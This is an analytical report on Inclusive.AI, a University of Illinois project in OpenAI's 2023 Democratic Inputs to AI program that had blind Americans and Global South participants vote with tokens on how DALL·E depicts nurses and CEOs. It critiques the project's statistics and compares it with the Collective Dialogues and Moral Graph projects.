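# Inclusive.AI in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program: what it found, how it compared and what critics say

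## The 2023 grant program and how Inclusive.AI worked

Inclusive.AI is a website where people discuss how an AI system should behave and then vote on changes to it. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built it in 2023 with colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford, using a grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, which funded ten teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI behavior. AI companies mostly write those rules in-house. The Illinois team wanted to include people whom such decisions tend to overlook, so it recruited blind people in the United States and people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. It asked them how OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, should handle stereotypes about who is a nurse and who is a chief executive.

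### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced the program on May 25, 2023, in a call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). It offered ten grants of $100,000. Every team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants, release its code under an open-source license and publish a report by October 20, fourteen weeks after the planned announcement of the winners. Inclusive.AI had 183 participants in its grant report, well short of the required 500.

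OpenAI defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange views, deliberate, and then reach a decision by a transparent method. Footnotes to the call allowed teams to recruit extra members of a minority if the question concerned that minority, and to decide the outcome by majority vote, through elected representatives or with a randomly drawn jury. Inclusive.AI needed that latitude because all its participants came from groups that its designers considered underserved.

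OpenAI limited the grants to questions about what an AI system should say, show or refuse, rather than whether or how anyone should build, sell or regulate it. It did so because it could adjust a model to follow a policy that a team's participants recommended, then test the altered version against the original. The company conceded that the public might also want a say in where people use AI, how it affects the economy and who shares the benefits, but it left those matters out. It supplied eight sample questions, on subjects ranging from medical advice to emotional support. The Illinois team chose the one about how varied the people in AI-generated images should be when someone asks for a picture of "a CEO" or "a nurse" without adding detail.

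OpenAI said in the call that participants' decisions would not bind it, "at least for now", and it cared less about the answers than about improving the process. It also asked applicants to guard against the ways such exercises fail, including participation washing, which means presenting consultation as shared power when those consulted cannot affect the decision. A program with non-binding results risks this from the start. OpenAI presented the grants as stepping stones and as a complement to government regulation of AI, not a substitute.

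OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that the program received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners and sought a range of backgrounds and methods.

### The team and its grant

Yang Wang and Yun Huang, associate professors of information sciences at the University of Illinois, led the project, according to the university's *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*. Wang studies privacy and security, and Huang studies crowdsourcing and how people work with AI. Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral student, led the work with them as a central part of her dissertation. Jongwon Park, an undergraduate in computer science, was the fourth Illinois member. Dawn Song, who co-directs a center on decentralized computing, and Yujin Kwon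 joined from Berkeley, and Jeff Hancock and Sunny Liu joined from Stanford's Social Media Lab.

The university put the grant at $110,000, while OpenAI's 2024 update still listed it as $100,000 a team. The university's figure appears to be right. Kindora's grant-search page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* also lists awards OpenAI has reported to the US tax authorities, including $110,000 to the University of Illinois Foundation for "Inclusive.AI Gifts". Several other grantees on the list also received somewhat more than the advertised $100,000.

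The team promised a ChatGPT plugin but delivered a standalone website. It planned to work with people from the Global South, people of color, disabled people, teenagers and the elderly, but tested the website only with people from the Global South and blind people. The researchers say on the project's page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, that they chose the image question because it had a direct, foreseeable effect on the people they wanted to reach.

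Sharma, Kwon and colleagues open their grant report, *Inclusive.AI*, with the example of Be My Eyes, an app that blind people use to get descriptions of what is in front of a camera. The app had added a feature that ran on an OpenAI model and would not describe people's faces and bodies. Blind users protested, and according to the researchers, nobody had asked them beforehand.

### A session on the platform

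The team borrowed its decision-making methods from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that make decisions by token votes under rules written in blockchain software. Members vote on proposals using tokens, which are units of voting power. Programs called smart contracts enforce the rules and, in some DAOs, also carry out the result. Sharma, Wang, Song and others had already studied these groups in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), which reported that over 4,000 had been created by 2022 and found that most depended on outside services to function.

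Participants signed up for Inclusive.AI with an email address, and a service called Web3Auth created a cryptocurrency wallet for each of them in the background. A smart contract then credited the wallet with voting tokens, so nobody had to buy any. The site randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the vote.

At the start of the main session, participants saw images that DALL·E had generated from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" and were asked whether they would want this presented differently. They could answer yes, no or maybe. An AI chatbot then kept asking them to clarify their answer, to turn a first reaction into a stated preference.

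The next phase was a forum, where participants in the same version of the experiment could read and answer one another. Those unsure how to begin could take a suggested topic, which the team had drawn from a pilot with 56 people in the United States and the Global South. It is hard to tell how much deliberation took place in the forums. Sharma and colleagues write in one passage of the grant report that all participants took part in them, but in another they count only the opening discussion of values and the vote as mandatory. The extent of deliberation matters because OpenAI's own definition of a democratic process included discussion among participants.

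The vote came last, on a proposal to update the current model. Participants had four options:

- keep the model as it is
- have it use additional information about the user
- have it track the user's preferences and apply them
- add specific flags or tags to requests, presumably so that users could mark what they wanted

Apart from keeping the model unchanged, every option on the ballot tailored the image to the person who asked for it. None specified who should appear in a picture of a nurse or a CEO, so the ballot turned a question about stereotypes into one about personalization. It also left out the option of producing several images and letting the user choose, which participants raised repeatedly in discussion.

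The grant report is inconsistent about who wrote the options. According to its description of the process, the team derived them from participants' conversations with the chatbot and with each other, and everyone could make proposals as well as vote. But according to its limitations section, only "AI actors" could create proposals in this round, and the team planned to let everyone do so later. Most likely, the researchers wrote the options themselves, standing in for an AI developer and drawing on what participants had said. Blind participants, who voted after the Global South participants, had the same four options, so their own discussions evidently added nothing to the list.

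The ballot ran on Snapshot, a voting tool that many DAOs use. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a later study about political videos that used the same platform, describes how participants finished voting by pressing "Cast Vote", which made their wallets sign a message proving that the vote was authentic. The ballot produced a public tally but triggered no change in DALL·E, and OpenAI had not promised one.

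### How the votes counted

Participants could divide their tokens among the four options. In half of the experiment's versions, each token counted as one vote, so someone who put half of their tokens on one option and a quarter on each of two others split their vote in those proportions. The researchers' papers call this rule "ranked" in some places and "weighted" in others, although participants did not rank the options. In OpenAI's video of a September 2023 demo day, *Democratic Inputs to AI: Grant Recipient Demo Day* (2023), the team explained that it used weighted choice "as a proxy" for ranked choice. Snapshot has a separate method for the ranked-choice voting used in public elections, which eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes. In this report, "weighted ranked voting" means splitting tokens among options.

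The other versions used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent. The advocacy group RadicalxChange, which OpenAI named as an inspiration in its call, explains in *Quadratic Voting* that one credit buys one vote, four buy two and nine buy three. The third vote for an option therefore takes five more tokens, and the fourth takes another seven.

The team combined each of these two rules with two ways of distributing tokens. In one, everyone received the same number. In the other, called the 20/80 distribution, 20% of participants received 80% of the tokens. A hypothetical example shows how much the counting rule matters when tokens are distributed unequally. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 tokens, and each person puts all their tokens on one option.

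| | 20 favored people | 80 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens each | 40 | 2.5 |
| Share of votes, one token, one vote | 80% | 20% |
| Votes each under the square-root rule | 6.32 | 1.58 |
| Total votes under the square-root rule | 126.5 | 126.5 |
| Share of votes, square-root rule | 50% | 50% |

Each person in the favored fifth has sixteen times as many tokens as anyone else but only four times as many votes. Since the others outnumber them four to one, the favored fifth still has half of the voting power.

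According to its user guide, *Voting types*, Snapshot's quadratic tally takes the square root of each person's tokens on an option and adds up the roots. It then adds a step by squaring the sum before converting the results into percentages. The two sides still tie, at 16,000 points each, but squaring widens the gap when the sides are uneven. If 20 of the 80 switched to the favored group's option, that option would get 62.5% in a plain count of square roots and about 74% under Snapshot's method. Squaring never changes the order of the options, so it affects only the margin. This assumes that the team used Snapshot's built-in quadratic setting, which seems likely.

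### Why the team thought tokens could protect minorities

Under majority voting, a small group such as blind users can lose every time, even on questions that hardly matter to anyone else. Sharma, now at Penn State, described the aim in the university's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools* as balancing majority rule against minority protection. The researchers had two tools for this.

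Quadratic voting gives each person votes equal to the square root of the tokens they spend. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) argues that underserved people often cannot gather many tokens, so a rule of one token, one vote lets richer members outvote them. Quadratic voting shrinks that advantage while still letting people spend more tokens on what they care about most. It works only if each person has one account. Someone who split 40 tokens evenly across 16 accounts would cast about 25 votes instead of about 6, and both Snapshot's guide and the team's own list of limitations identify fake accounts as a weakness.

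The other tool was unequal token distribution. If equal tokens would leave a minority outvoted, the organizers can give its members more, for example when the proposal concerns a feature for people with impaired vision. Quadratic voting reduces the effect of those extra tokens, though. In the illustration above, if the favored 20 were the minority, it would cut their share of the votes from 80% to 50%.

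The experiment also did not give the extra tokens to a minority group. The researchers labeled the fifth of voters who received more tokens "early adopters", and in the round with blind users, every voter was blind, regardless of how many tokens they held. Sharma and colleagues do not explain in the main text of their 2026 paper how they chose who got more. The 20/80 condition is better understood as a model of a community in which a few members hold most of the power than as a test of giving vulnerable people extra votes.

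Whether quadratic voting favors people with intense preferences also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 people again, now with ten tokens each. Thirty put all their tokens on the fourth option, the only one they care about, and the other seventy split theirs evenly among the remaining three. Under weighted ranked voting, the fourth option wins with 300 tokens to about 233 for each rival. Under quadratic voting, it comes last with about 95 votes to 128, because people get more total votes by spreading their tokens than by concentrating them. Quadratic voting helps people with few tokens against people with many, but when everyone has the same number, it gives a determined minority less weight than weighted ranked voting does.

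## What the Inclusive.AI votes found

The clearest result is that participants in every version of the Inclusive.AI experiment put most of their tokens on options that would change DALL·E and few on keeping it as it was. The team also wanted to know whether the voting rule affects the outcome and whether people find some rules more democratic than others. The evidence on both questions is weak, and some of the published numbers contradict the text around them.

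### Who took part

The team ran the experiment in two rounds, first with people from the Global South and then with blind people in the United States. The website assigned people to the four voting arrangements at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large enough difference between them probably comes from the arrangements.

Sharma and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, a Facebook post and direct messages, according to their 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They also mention answering questions through Prolific, a site where researchers hire survey participants, so some people may have come from there. Participants had to be adults who already used a generative AI tool. Each received a $40 Amazon gift card for about an hour's work.

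About 77% of the participants were under 35, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 52% used tools like ChatGPT almost every day. The researchers write that their groups reflect the demographic proportions of blind users and people from the Global South, but recruiting through contacts and Facebook doesn't ensure that.

Sources differ on the number of participants. In the grant report, Sharma and colleagues count 183 people, 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The total in the 2026 paper is 177 because its voting results include only 75 blind participants, and the researchers do not explain what happened to the other six. The total is 235 on the University of Illinois project page and in the abstract of a talk by Sharma in December 2023. That figure probably includes the 56 people in the pilot, although adding them to the other totals gives 239 or 233. All three totals are less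 than half of the required 500.

Both papers give the same demographic percentages, which fit yet another total, 184. By those percentages, 108 people identified with the Democratic, Republican or Libertarian party, but at most 81 took part in the American round. At least 27 people in the Global South round therefore seem to have chosen an American party. Either some of them lived in the United States or the question did not suit them.

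### How people voted

The table gives the average percentage of tokens that people in each group put on each option, rounded from the figures in the 2026 paper.

| Group | People | Keep the model | Use more user information | Track user preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal tokens | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
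| Global South, weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal tokens | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind US users, weighted, equal tokens | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind US users, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

Keeping the model as it was got between 5% and 16%, when an even split would have given it 25%.

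Sharma and colleagues conclude in the grant report that different voting arrangements produced different winners, but these averages offer little support for that. In the Global South round, tracking user preferences came first in all four groups. Among blind participants, flags or tags came first in three groups and tracking in the fourth. One of those leads was only two percentage points in a group of 19 people, where chance could easily move an average by five points.

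The averages count everyone equally but the official tallies did not, so the tallies may have had different winners. Among the 18 blind participants who used weighted ranked voting with 20/80 tokens, about four would have held 80% of the tokens, enough to decide the result among themselves. A different winner in that group could reflect only what those four people wanted.

The researchers used a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares all four options at once, to check whether the voting rule affected how people spread their tokens. In the Global South round, they found a difference between quadratic and weighted ranked voting, with a P-value of about 0.02. If the rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They found no significant difference among blind participants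 (P about 0.37). The distribution of tokens among participants made no detectable difference in either round (P=0.63 and P=0.40).

Most of the difference between the voting methods in the Global South round came from one option, using more information about the user, which got about 27% of tokens under weighted ranked voting and 15% under quadratic voting. The other three options together gained only about half of that difference, because the four shares add up to 93% under weighted ranked voting and 87% under quadratic voting. Perhaps some people left tokens unspent, or the researchers counted people who never voted as zeros. The researchers do not explain the missing tokens, so the significant result may partly reflect incomplete ballots.

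Sharma and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the effect of the voting rule could depend on how the tokens were distributed. None of its P-values is below 0.05. The P-value for the voting rule in the Global South round rises to 0.11. The lowest is 0.08, for token distribution among blind participants, which the researchers call significant although it misses the usual 0.05 threshold. That result seems to come from the 36 blind participants who used weighted ranked voting. In that group, flags or tags got 41% with equal tokens and 22% with 20/80 tokens.

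The more complicated test does not rule out an effect in the Global South round, though. It is less sensitive to the effect of the rule alone, and it showed no sign that this effect depended on the token distribution there (P=0.93), so the simpler test is probably the better one to rely on. Overall, there is modest evidence of an effect in one of the two rounds.

### How people judged the process

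Participants liked the experience. On a seven-point scale, their average ratings were 6.2 for whether it was enjoyable or meaningful, 6.1 for whether their contributions would be used appropriately, and 5.8 for whether they would trust the process to reflect public consensus on stereotypes. Sharma and colleagues attribute these scores to all 177 participants, but the underlying percentages are consistent with 138 people answering. If dissatisfied participants were more likely to skip the questions, the averages are too high. Some participants may also have given generous ratings because the researchers knew them or were paying them $40.

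The researchers conclude that a process like theirs can increase satisfaction and equity compared with centralized decisions by AI companies. The experiment cannot show this, because everyone in it voted. It had no group for whom OpenAI made the decision, and none that discussed the issue without voting. The researchers list comparisons with top-down moderation and expert audits as future work.

They also write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The closest method in the experiment to one person, one vote was weighted ranked voting with equal tokens. All the participants came from underserved groups, so there was no outside majority relative to which they could gain influence.

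The experiment was better suited to comparing the four voting arrangements with one another. Participants rated statements about the process on a five-point scale, including some adapted from questions in Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures how democratic countries are. Some of these fit a website poorly, such as a set about judicial constraints on the executive, because Inclusive.AI has neither courts nor an executive.

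People who used quadratic voting rated it 0.39 points higher for fairness than people who used weighted ranked voting rated that method (P=0.037). They also rated it 0.26 points higher for political equality, though that difference narrowly missed significance. But they rated it 0.22 points lower for participatory democracy (P=0.044) and 0.20 points lower for civil liberties (P=0.022). They also rated it 0.21 points lower (P=0.059) for liberal democracy, which concerns the protection of individual and minority rights, even though the team chose quadratic voting partly to protect minorities.

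Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens highest for giving them a meaningful voice. Quadratic voting raised that rating by 0.62 points more when tokens were equal than when they were unequal (P=0.003). The pattern was similar for deliberative democracy, at 0.60 points (P=0.033). The researchers recommend quadratic voting with equal tokens mainly because of these results.

Several other results have signs that don't match the text. Sharma and colleagues write that participants found quadratic voting better at maintaining order, but the coefficient is −0.33, which would normally mean a lower rating. They also write that equal tokens made the process seem more decisive, but that coefficient is −0.43. Swapped labels for equal and unequal tokens would explain the second result, but correcting them would also reverse the findings on electoral democracy and unexpected outcomes, whose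 signs match the text.

Alternatively, the survey may have worded some statements negatively, so that a lower score meant a better opinion. In the grant report, however, the statements about order and decisiveness are positive. It is safest to disregard both results until someone resolves this. The researchers have posted their data online, so others could check.

The number of tests is a further problem. The survey produced 23 measures of how people saw the process. If the researchers tested each for the effects of the voting rule, the token distribution and the two combined, they ran 69 tests, and chance alone would make three or four significant, compared with the roughly ten they report. The main text mentions no correction. A common one divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and under it neither the fairness result nor the one about having a voice would remain significant.

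The best-supported finding is that people with equal tokens were less worried that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost a full point on the five-point scale (P below 0.001). That is a reason to give everyone the same number of tokens, but not a reason to prefer quadratic voting over weighted ranked voting.

The researchers also tested 414 correlations between these 23 measures and 18 questions about attitudes to AI. About 20 would be significant by chance. The correlations they highlight are modest, mostly around 0.3. For example, people who trusted AI developers to act when something went wrong were more likely to see the rule of law in the voting process, though this may be because trusting people give higher ratings to everything.

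### What participants said about stereotypes

Neither group rejected stereotypes outright. Some participants from the Global South said nearly all nurses in their countries were women, so DALL·E's picture was accurate. An American made a similar argument, citing a figure of 86%, but wanted the model to offer several images to choose from. A few participants thought representation mattered more than statistical accuracy.

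Sharma and colleagues later describe this as a disagreement between people from the Global South, who accepted a female nurse as accurate, and Americans, who were less tolerant of such images. Their own evidence does not fit this well, since the American who cited the 86% figure was defending the stereotype. The Americans were less tolerant of inaccurate output in general. They wanted the model to be either fully accurate or open about its mistakes, while participants from the Global South were happier with a "middle ground" that showed some diversity without confusing people.

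Another apparent cultural difference may be due to eyesight. Some participants from the Global South found it odd that the nurse and the CEO stood so close together, and the researchers note that none of the Americans raised this concern. But the American participants were blind, so they would have known how close the two figures were only if a description had included this. Because the two rounds differed in both country and eyesight, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

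Blind participants wanted AI images to include people with disabilities as well as people of different ethnic and racial backgrounds. Some participants worried that tailoring images to each user would narrow people's exposure to other cultures, or that companies would misuse the personal data it required. Tracking user preferences, the option these concerns apply to, was the most popular in five of the eight groups. The researchers do not report whether the participants who raised the concerns voted against it.

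Participants also made more scattered comments to the chatbot than in the forums, where they gave more considered answers and disagreed more often. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots' tendency to agree with users may explain the difference. If so, a process that relied only on chatbot interviews would make participants look more united than they are.

Several participant quotations differ between the grant report and the 2026 paper, so they are a better guide to the themes people raised than to their exact words. In both, for instance, one person calls quadratic voting among the fairest experiences they have had, but the remark that "no one had special influence" appears only in the paper. Some differences may come from choosing longer or shorter excerpts, but in other cases the wording itself has changed.

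### The presidential debate study

Sharma and colleagues used the platform again for their study of political videos, published in 2025. They first interviewed ten journalists and media specialists, who helped them choose a video. They then recruited 114 American adults through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and paid them $30 each. Unlike in the first experiment, they did not limit participation to underserved groups.

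Participants read GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, then voted under the same four arrangements as before. The options were to keep the model as it was, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyze the speakers' emotions.

The journalists found the model's summary accurate but flat. It left out personal attacks, hostility between the candidates, and background that a news audience would need. Members of the public also wanted the emotions included but put more emphasis on facts. One suggested highlighting false statements in red and true ones in green. As in the first experiment, group discussions contained more concern and debate than conversations with the chatbot, which tended to start positively.

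More specific facts came first in all four groups, averaging 33% to 43% of tokens. Analyzing emotions came second, and keeping the current model came last. Sharma and colleagues describe these preferences as stable across the voting rules, but they write in the abstract that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes". The significant effects they found were on how people felt about the process. As in the first experiment, people mostly agreed that the model should change, and there is little sign that the voting rule affected which change they preferred.

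The researchers also argue that participants with extra tokens influenced the outcome, because the gap between the second and third options was smaller in the 20/80 groups. But the averages they cite weight every participant equally, regardless of tokens, so extra voting power cannot have narrowed that gap.

The results showed some signs of a partisan divide. Republicans seemed less likely than Democrats to vote for more facts (P=0.084) and more likely to vote for user feedback (P=0.054), but neither difference was statistically significant, and only about 25 participants were Republicans. Republicans were also more confident that the process let them help shape AI models, by about half a point on a five-point scale (P=0.007).

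In both studies, equal tokens made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. In the debate study, quadratic voting also reduced that worry, and the two together reduced it by more than the sum of their separate effects (P=0.002). Equal tokens also raised ratings for political equality by 0.81 points (P<0.001). These results strengthen the evidence for equal tokens, whose benefit was already the best-supported finding of the first experiment.

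The evidence for combining equal tokens with quadratic voting is less consistent. When participants in the second experiment rated the voting process overall, the groups' averages were close. Quadratic voting with equal tokens, which the team had recommended after the first experiment, had the lowest average, at 3.89 out of 5, and quadratic voting with 20/80 tokens had the highest, at 4.17.

The studies conflict most directly on ratings of liberal democracy. In the first, people who used quadratic voting gave ratings 0.21 points lower. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *From Experts to the Public*, an early version of the debate study, report that quadratic voting raised the rating by 0.25 points (P=0.036). The abstract of the 2025 version repeats the claim, but the results section gives no figure for it. The participants and topic were different, which might explain the opposite results.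 But both results are close to the threshold for significance and come from surveys with many measures, so quadratic voting most likely has no consistent effect on how people rate liberal democracy. Its effect on political equality was positive in both studies, at 0.26 points in the first and 0.49 in the early version of the second.

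## OpenAI's January 2024 report and the comparison with other grantees

Inclusive.AI compared ways of voting, while two other teams in OpenAI's program tried to produce something a developer could use more directly. Collective Dialogues wrote policies for AI assistants, and Democratic Fine-Tuning built the Moral Graph, a map of people's values for use in training a model. OpenAI drew on all three in the report it published on January 16, 2024. The report mentions Inclusive.AI twice, and one of those mentions claims more than the project's data support.

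### Collective Dialogues

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that starts with an open question, such as how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice, and ends with a short written policy. The team used an online discussion platform from Remesh, the company where Andrew Konya works.

The process begins with a discussion among 250 to 300 people, recruited to match the US population. They read background material, answer questions in their own words and vote on whether they agree with one another's answers. Because there are hundreds of answers, each person votes on a small share of them and software predicts their other votes.

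The team then looks for answers that opposed groups both support, a method researchers call bridging-based ranking. For each answer, it calculates the percentage of each demographic group that agrees and keeps the lowest figure. An answer that 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept scores 40, so it ranks below one that 60% of each party accept.

GPT-4 summarizes the top answers and drafts policy clauses from them. It also finds the answer closest to each clause and estimates how well that answer justifies the clause. The organizers choose by hand which clauses go into the first draft.

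Experts then revise the draft. The team found them through its own contacts, and they included doctors, AI policy specialists and United Nations staff. Another 250 to 300 members of the public comment on the revised draft, and the organizers adjust it and collect the most popular arguments for and against it. Finally, 1,000 people read the policy and those arguments, then vote on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

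The team ran the process three times, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 people. Recruiting participants cost between $9,500 and $12,000, not including staff time. Support for the finished policies was 75% for medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts, and it never fell below 70% in any demographic group the team measured. The vaccine policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even though one clause requires the assistant to trust medical journals over drug companies when they disagree.

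These are high figures for such a divisive subject. But voters judged a single finished policy without comparing it to an alternative, such as the rules OpenAI's own staff had written. People also agree readily in this format. On one results screen from the vaccine discussion, an estimated 55% agreed that the AI should avoid the subject and leave it to professionals, and also 55% agreed that it should set out the arguments on each side. If those estimates are right, at least 10% agreed with both.

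*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also objects that a statement can count as bridging without representing the whole group. If 90 people belong to one party and 10 to another, a statement that appeals to 80% of the larger party and 30% of the smaller has 75 supporters but scores only 30. One that appeals to 40% of each party scores 40 and ranks higher, although 60 of the 100 people reject it. The final vote is a good safeguard against this because it would expose a policy that most people opposed.

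The team has since used the method in an active conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes dialogues with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza held separate discussions, then a joint one. The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

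Ranking by the lowest level of support suited this setting because the organizers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn anyone away. They added a second ranking method, borrowed from the Community Notes feature on X, which infers the main line of disagreement from the votes. The participants were already committed to peacebuilding, though, so their agreement is not evidence that the wider public would agree. The researchers call the project a case study rather than research.

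### The Moral Graph

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, thought voting on short statements was the wrong approach because people tend to offer slogans and the statements that win broad support are often vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead defines values as what people pay attention to when making a choice and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second reflects a value. Lowe did most of his work on the project while a researcher at OpenAI.

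Participants chose one of three questions for ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old behave, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed them about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If they replied with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good the rule was supposed to achieve, or for a story from their own life.

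The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. In the abortion case, one criterion was whether the answer encouraged the girl to make her own choice without pushing another agenda, and another was whether it helped her find people with more life experience to talk to. A single answer could do both, so the team thinks many apparent conflicts between values disappear when people describe them this way.

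Participants then judged which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's and labeled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the Moral Graph.

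To find the wisest values in each context, the team used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. If people judge value A wiser than value B, and value C wiser than value A, then C gets some credit for A's win over B as well as for its own win over A. The team hoped this would bring out expert knowledge without anyone having to choose the experts. Its example is "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. This result is promising, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 of 60 conversations with these women.

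The team tested the process on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes. The process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair. People who started with ideological statements were no less likely than others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

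Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two public consultations like the one Anthropic had used to write principles for a model, in which people vote on one another's short statements. Participants rated the Moral Graph process higher than these consultations on every legitimacy question the team compared. This comparison is better evidence than satisfaction scores alone, although the team that ran it had also designed the Moral Graph process.

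The judgments of wisdom are less convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. The team acknowledges this risk. It also presents the graph as coherent because it contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the last. But 100 arrows cover at most about 3% of the possible pairs among 85 values, so contradictions had few chances to appear.

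Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, a review of all ten grant projects, question whether values that people share across political lines are specific enough to guide a model. Republicans and Democrats may both respect the wisdom of elders, for example, but that doesn't determine what a chatbot should say. The cards are more specific, since each lists what to pay attention to and each arrow has a context. Whether this is enough depends on how a model trained on them behaves. The team had not yet trained one when it published its own paper, but said it was doing so with a larger graph.

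The method has since become part of a wider research program. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents it as an example of a "thick" model of value, which records people's preferences and the criteria behind their choices. The paper's proposed uses for such models include preventing AI systems from manipulating people and helping them negotiate.

### How the three projects compare

| | Inclusive.AI | Collective Dialogues | Moral Graph |
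|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should DALL·E change how it depicts a nurse and a CEO? | How should AI assistants handle medical advice, vaccines and wars? | What should ChatGPT consider when it answers three divisive questions? |
| Participants | About 180 blind Americans and people from the Global South | 1,500 to 1,600 per topic, representative of the US | 500, representative of the US |
| Output | Votes on four options | Three written policies | 85 values, with 100 judgments about which are wiser |
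| What the team measured | Votes and opinions of the process under four voting arrangements | Support for each policy, overall and by group | Whether people felt represented and thought the result fair |
| Possible use by a developer | Choosing a feature to develop, or a voting rule for later decisions | Guidelines for a model's answers | Scoring a model's answers during training |

Inclusive.AI is the only one of the three that randomly assigned people to different versions of its process, so it was best placed to show whether the rules of a vote matter. But its output would be the hardest for a developer to use. A vote to "track user preferences" doesn't specify which preferences, how to track them or what the image of the nurse should look like. A model could more easily follow an instruction to prefer medical journals to drug companies.

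Moats and Ganguly point out that Inclusive.AI was the only one of the ten projects to specifically target groups that representative samples may neglect. They argue that small groups remain marginal in such samples because larger ones outvote them. The Collective Dialogues team tried to prevent this by checking support within groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, but not disability. A sample of 1,000 Americans would include few blind people anyway. A policy that blind users found unworkable could therefore have passed with strong support from every group the team measured.

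Moats and Ganguly also criticize most of the teams for asking people for abstract principles instead of problems or experiences. The criticism applies less to Inclusive.AI, whose ballot listed possible changes to a product.

Inclusive.AI and Collective Dialogues asked participants nearly identical questions about their experience, which allows a rough comparison. In Collective Dialogues, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 75% trusted the process and 79% expected the organizers to use their contributions appropriately. The corresponding figures for Inclusive.AI were about 96%, 86% and 91%, summing the percentages that Sharma and colleagues give. These higher figures don't show that Inclusive.AI had the better process, because the two projects also recruited and paid participants differently. Inclusive.AI recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and paid about three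 times as much as Collective Dialogues, which used an online recruitment service and paid $12 to $15 an hour.

### The five lessons

OpenAI organized its January 2024 report around five lessons:

- **Public opinion can change often.** OpenAI names Democratic Fine-Tuning, Inclusive.AI and Case Law, a University of Washington project that collected judgments about specific cases.
- **It is hard to reach people across the digital divide.** The examples are the Philippine news site Rappler, which had trouble with speech recognition in Filipino languages, and Ubuntu-AI, which built a platform to pay African artists for contributing to machine learning.
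- **Polarized groups can agree, but small groups with strong views may lose out.** This draws on Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI and Recursive Public, all of which looked for proposals with support across divides.
- **Seeking consensus can conflict with representing diverse views.** OpenAI cites Inclusive.AI and Generative Social Choice, a Harvard-led project that used mathematical theory to select a few statements covering a range of opinion.
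- **People have both hopes and fears about AI in government.** The evidence comes from Collective Dialogues, Recursive Public and Deliberation at Scale, which held small group discussions by video.

The lesson about changing opinions has the least support in the report. OpenAI writes that many teams saw views change frequently, even from day to day, but it doesn't say which teams or by how much. It names three projects there, but only as examples of different ways to record opinions. Inclusive.AI could not have shown day-to-day change, because each participant voted only once.

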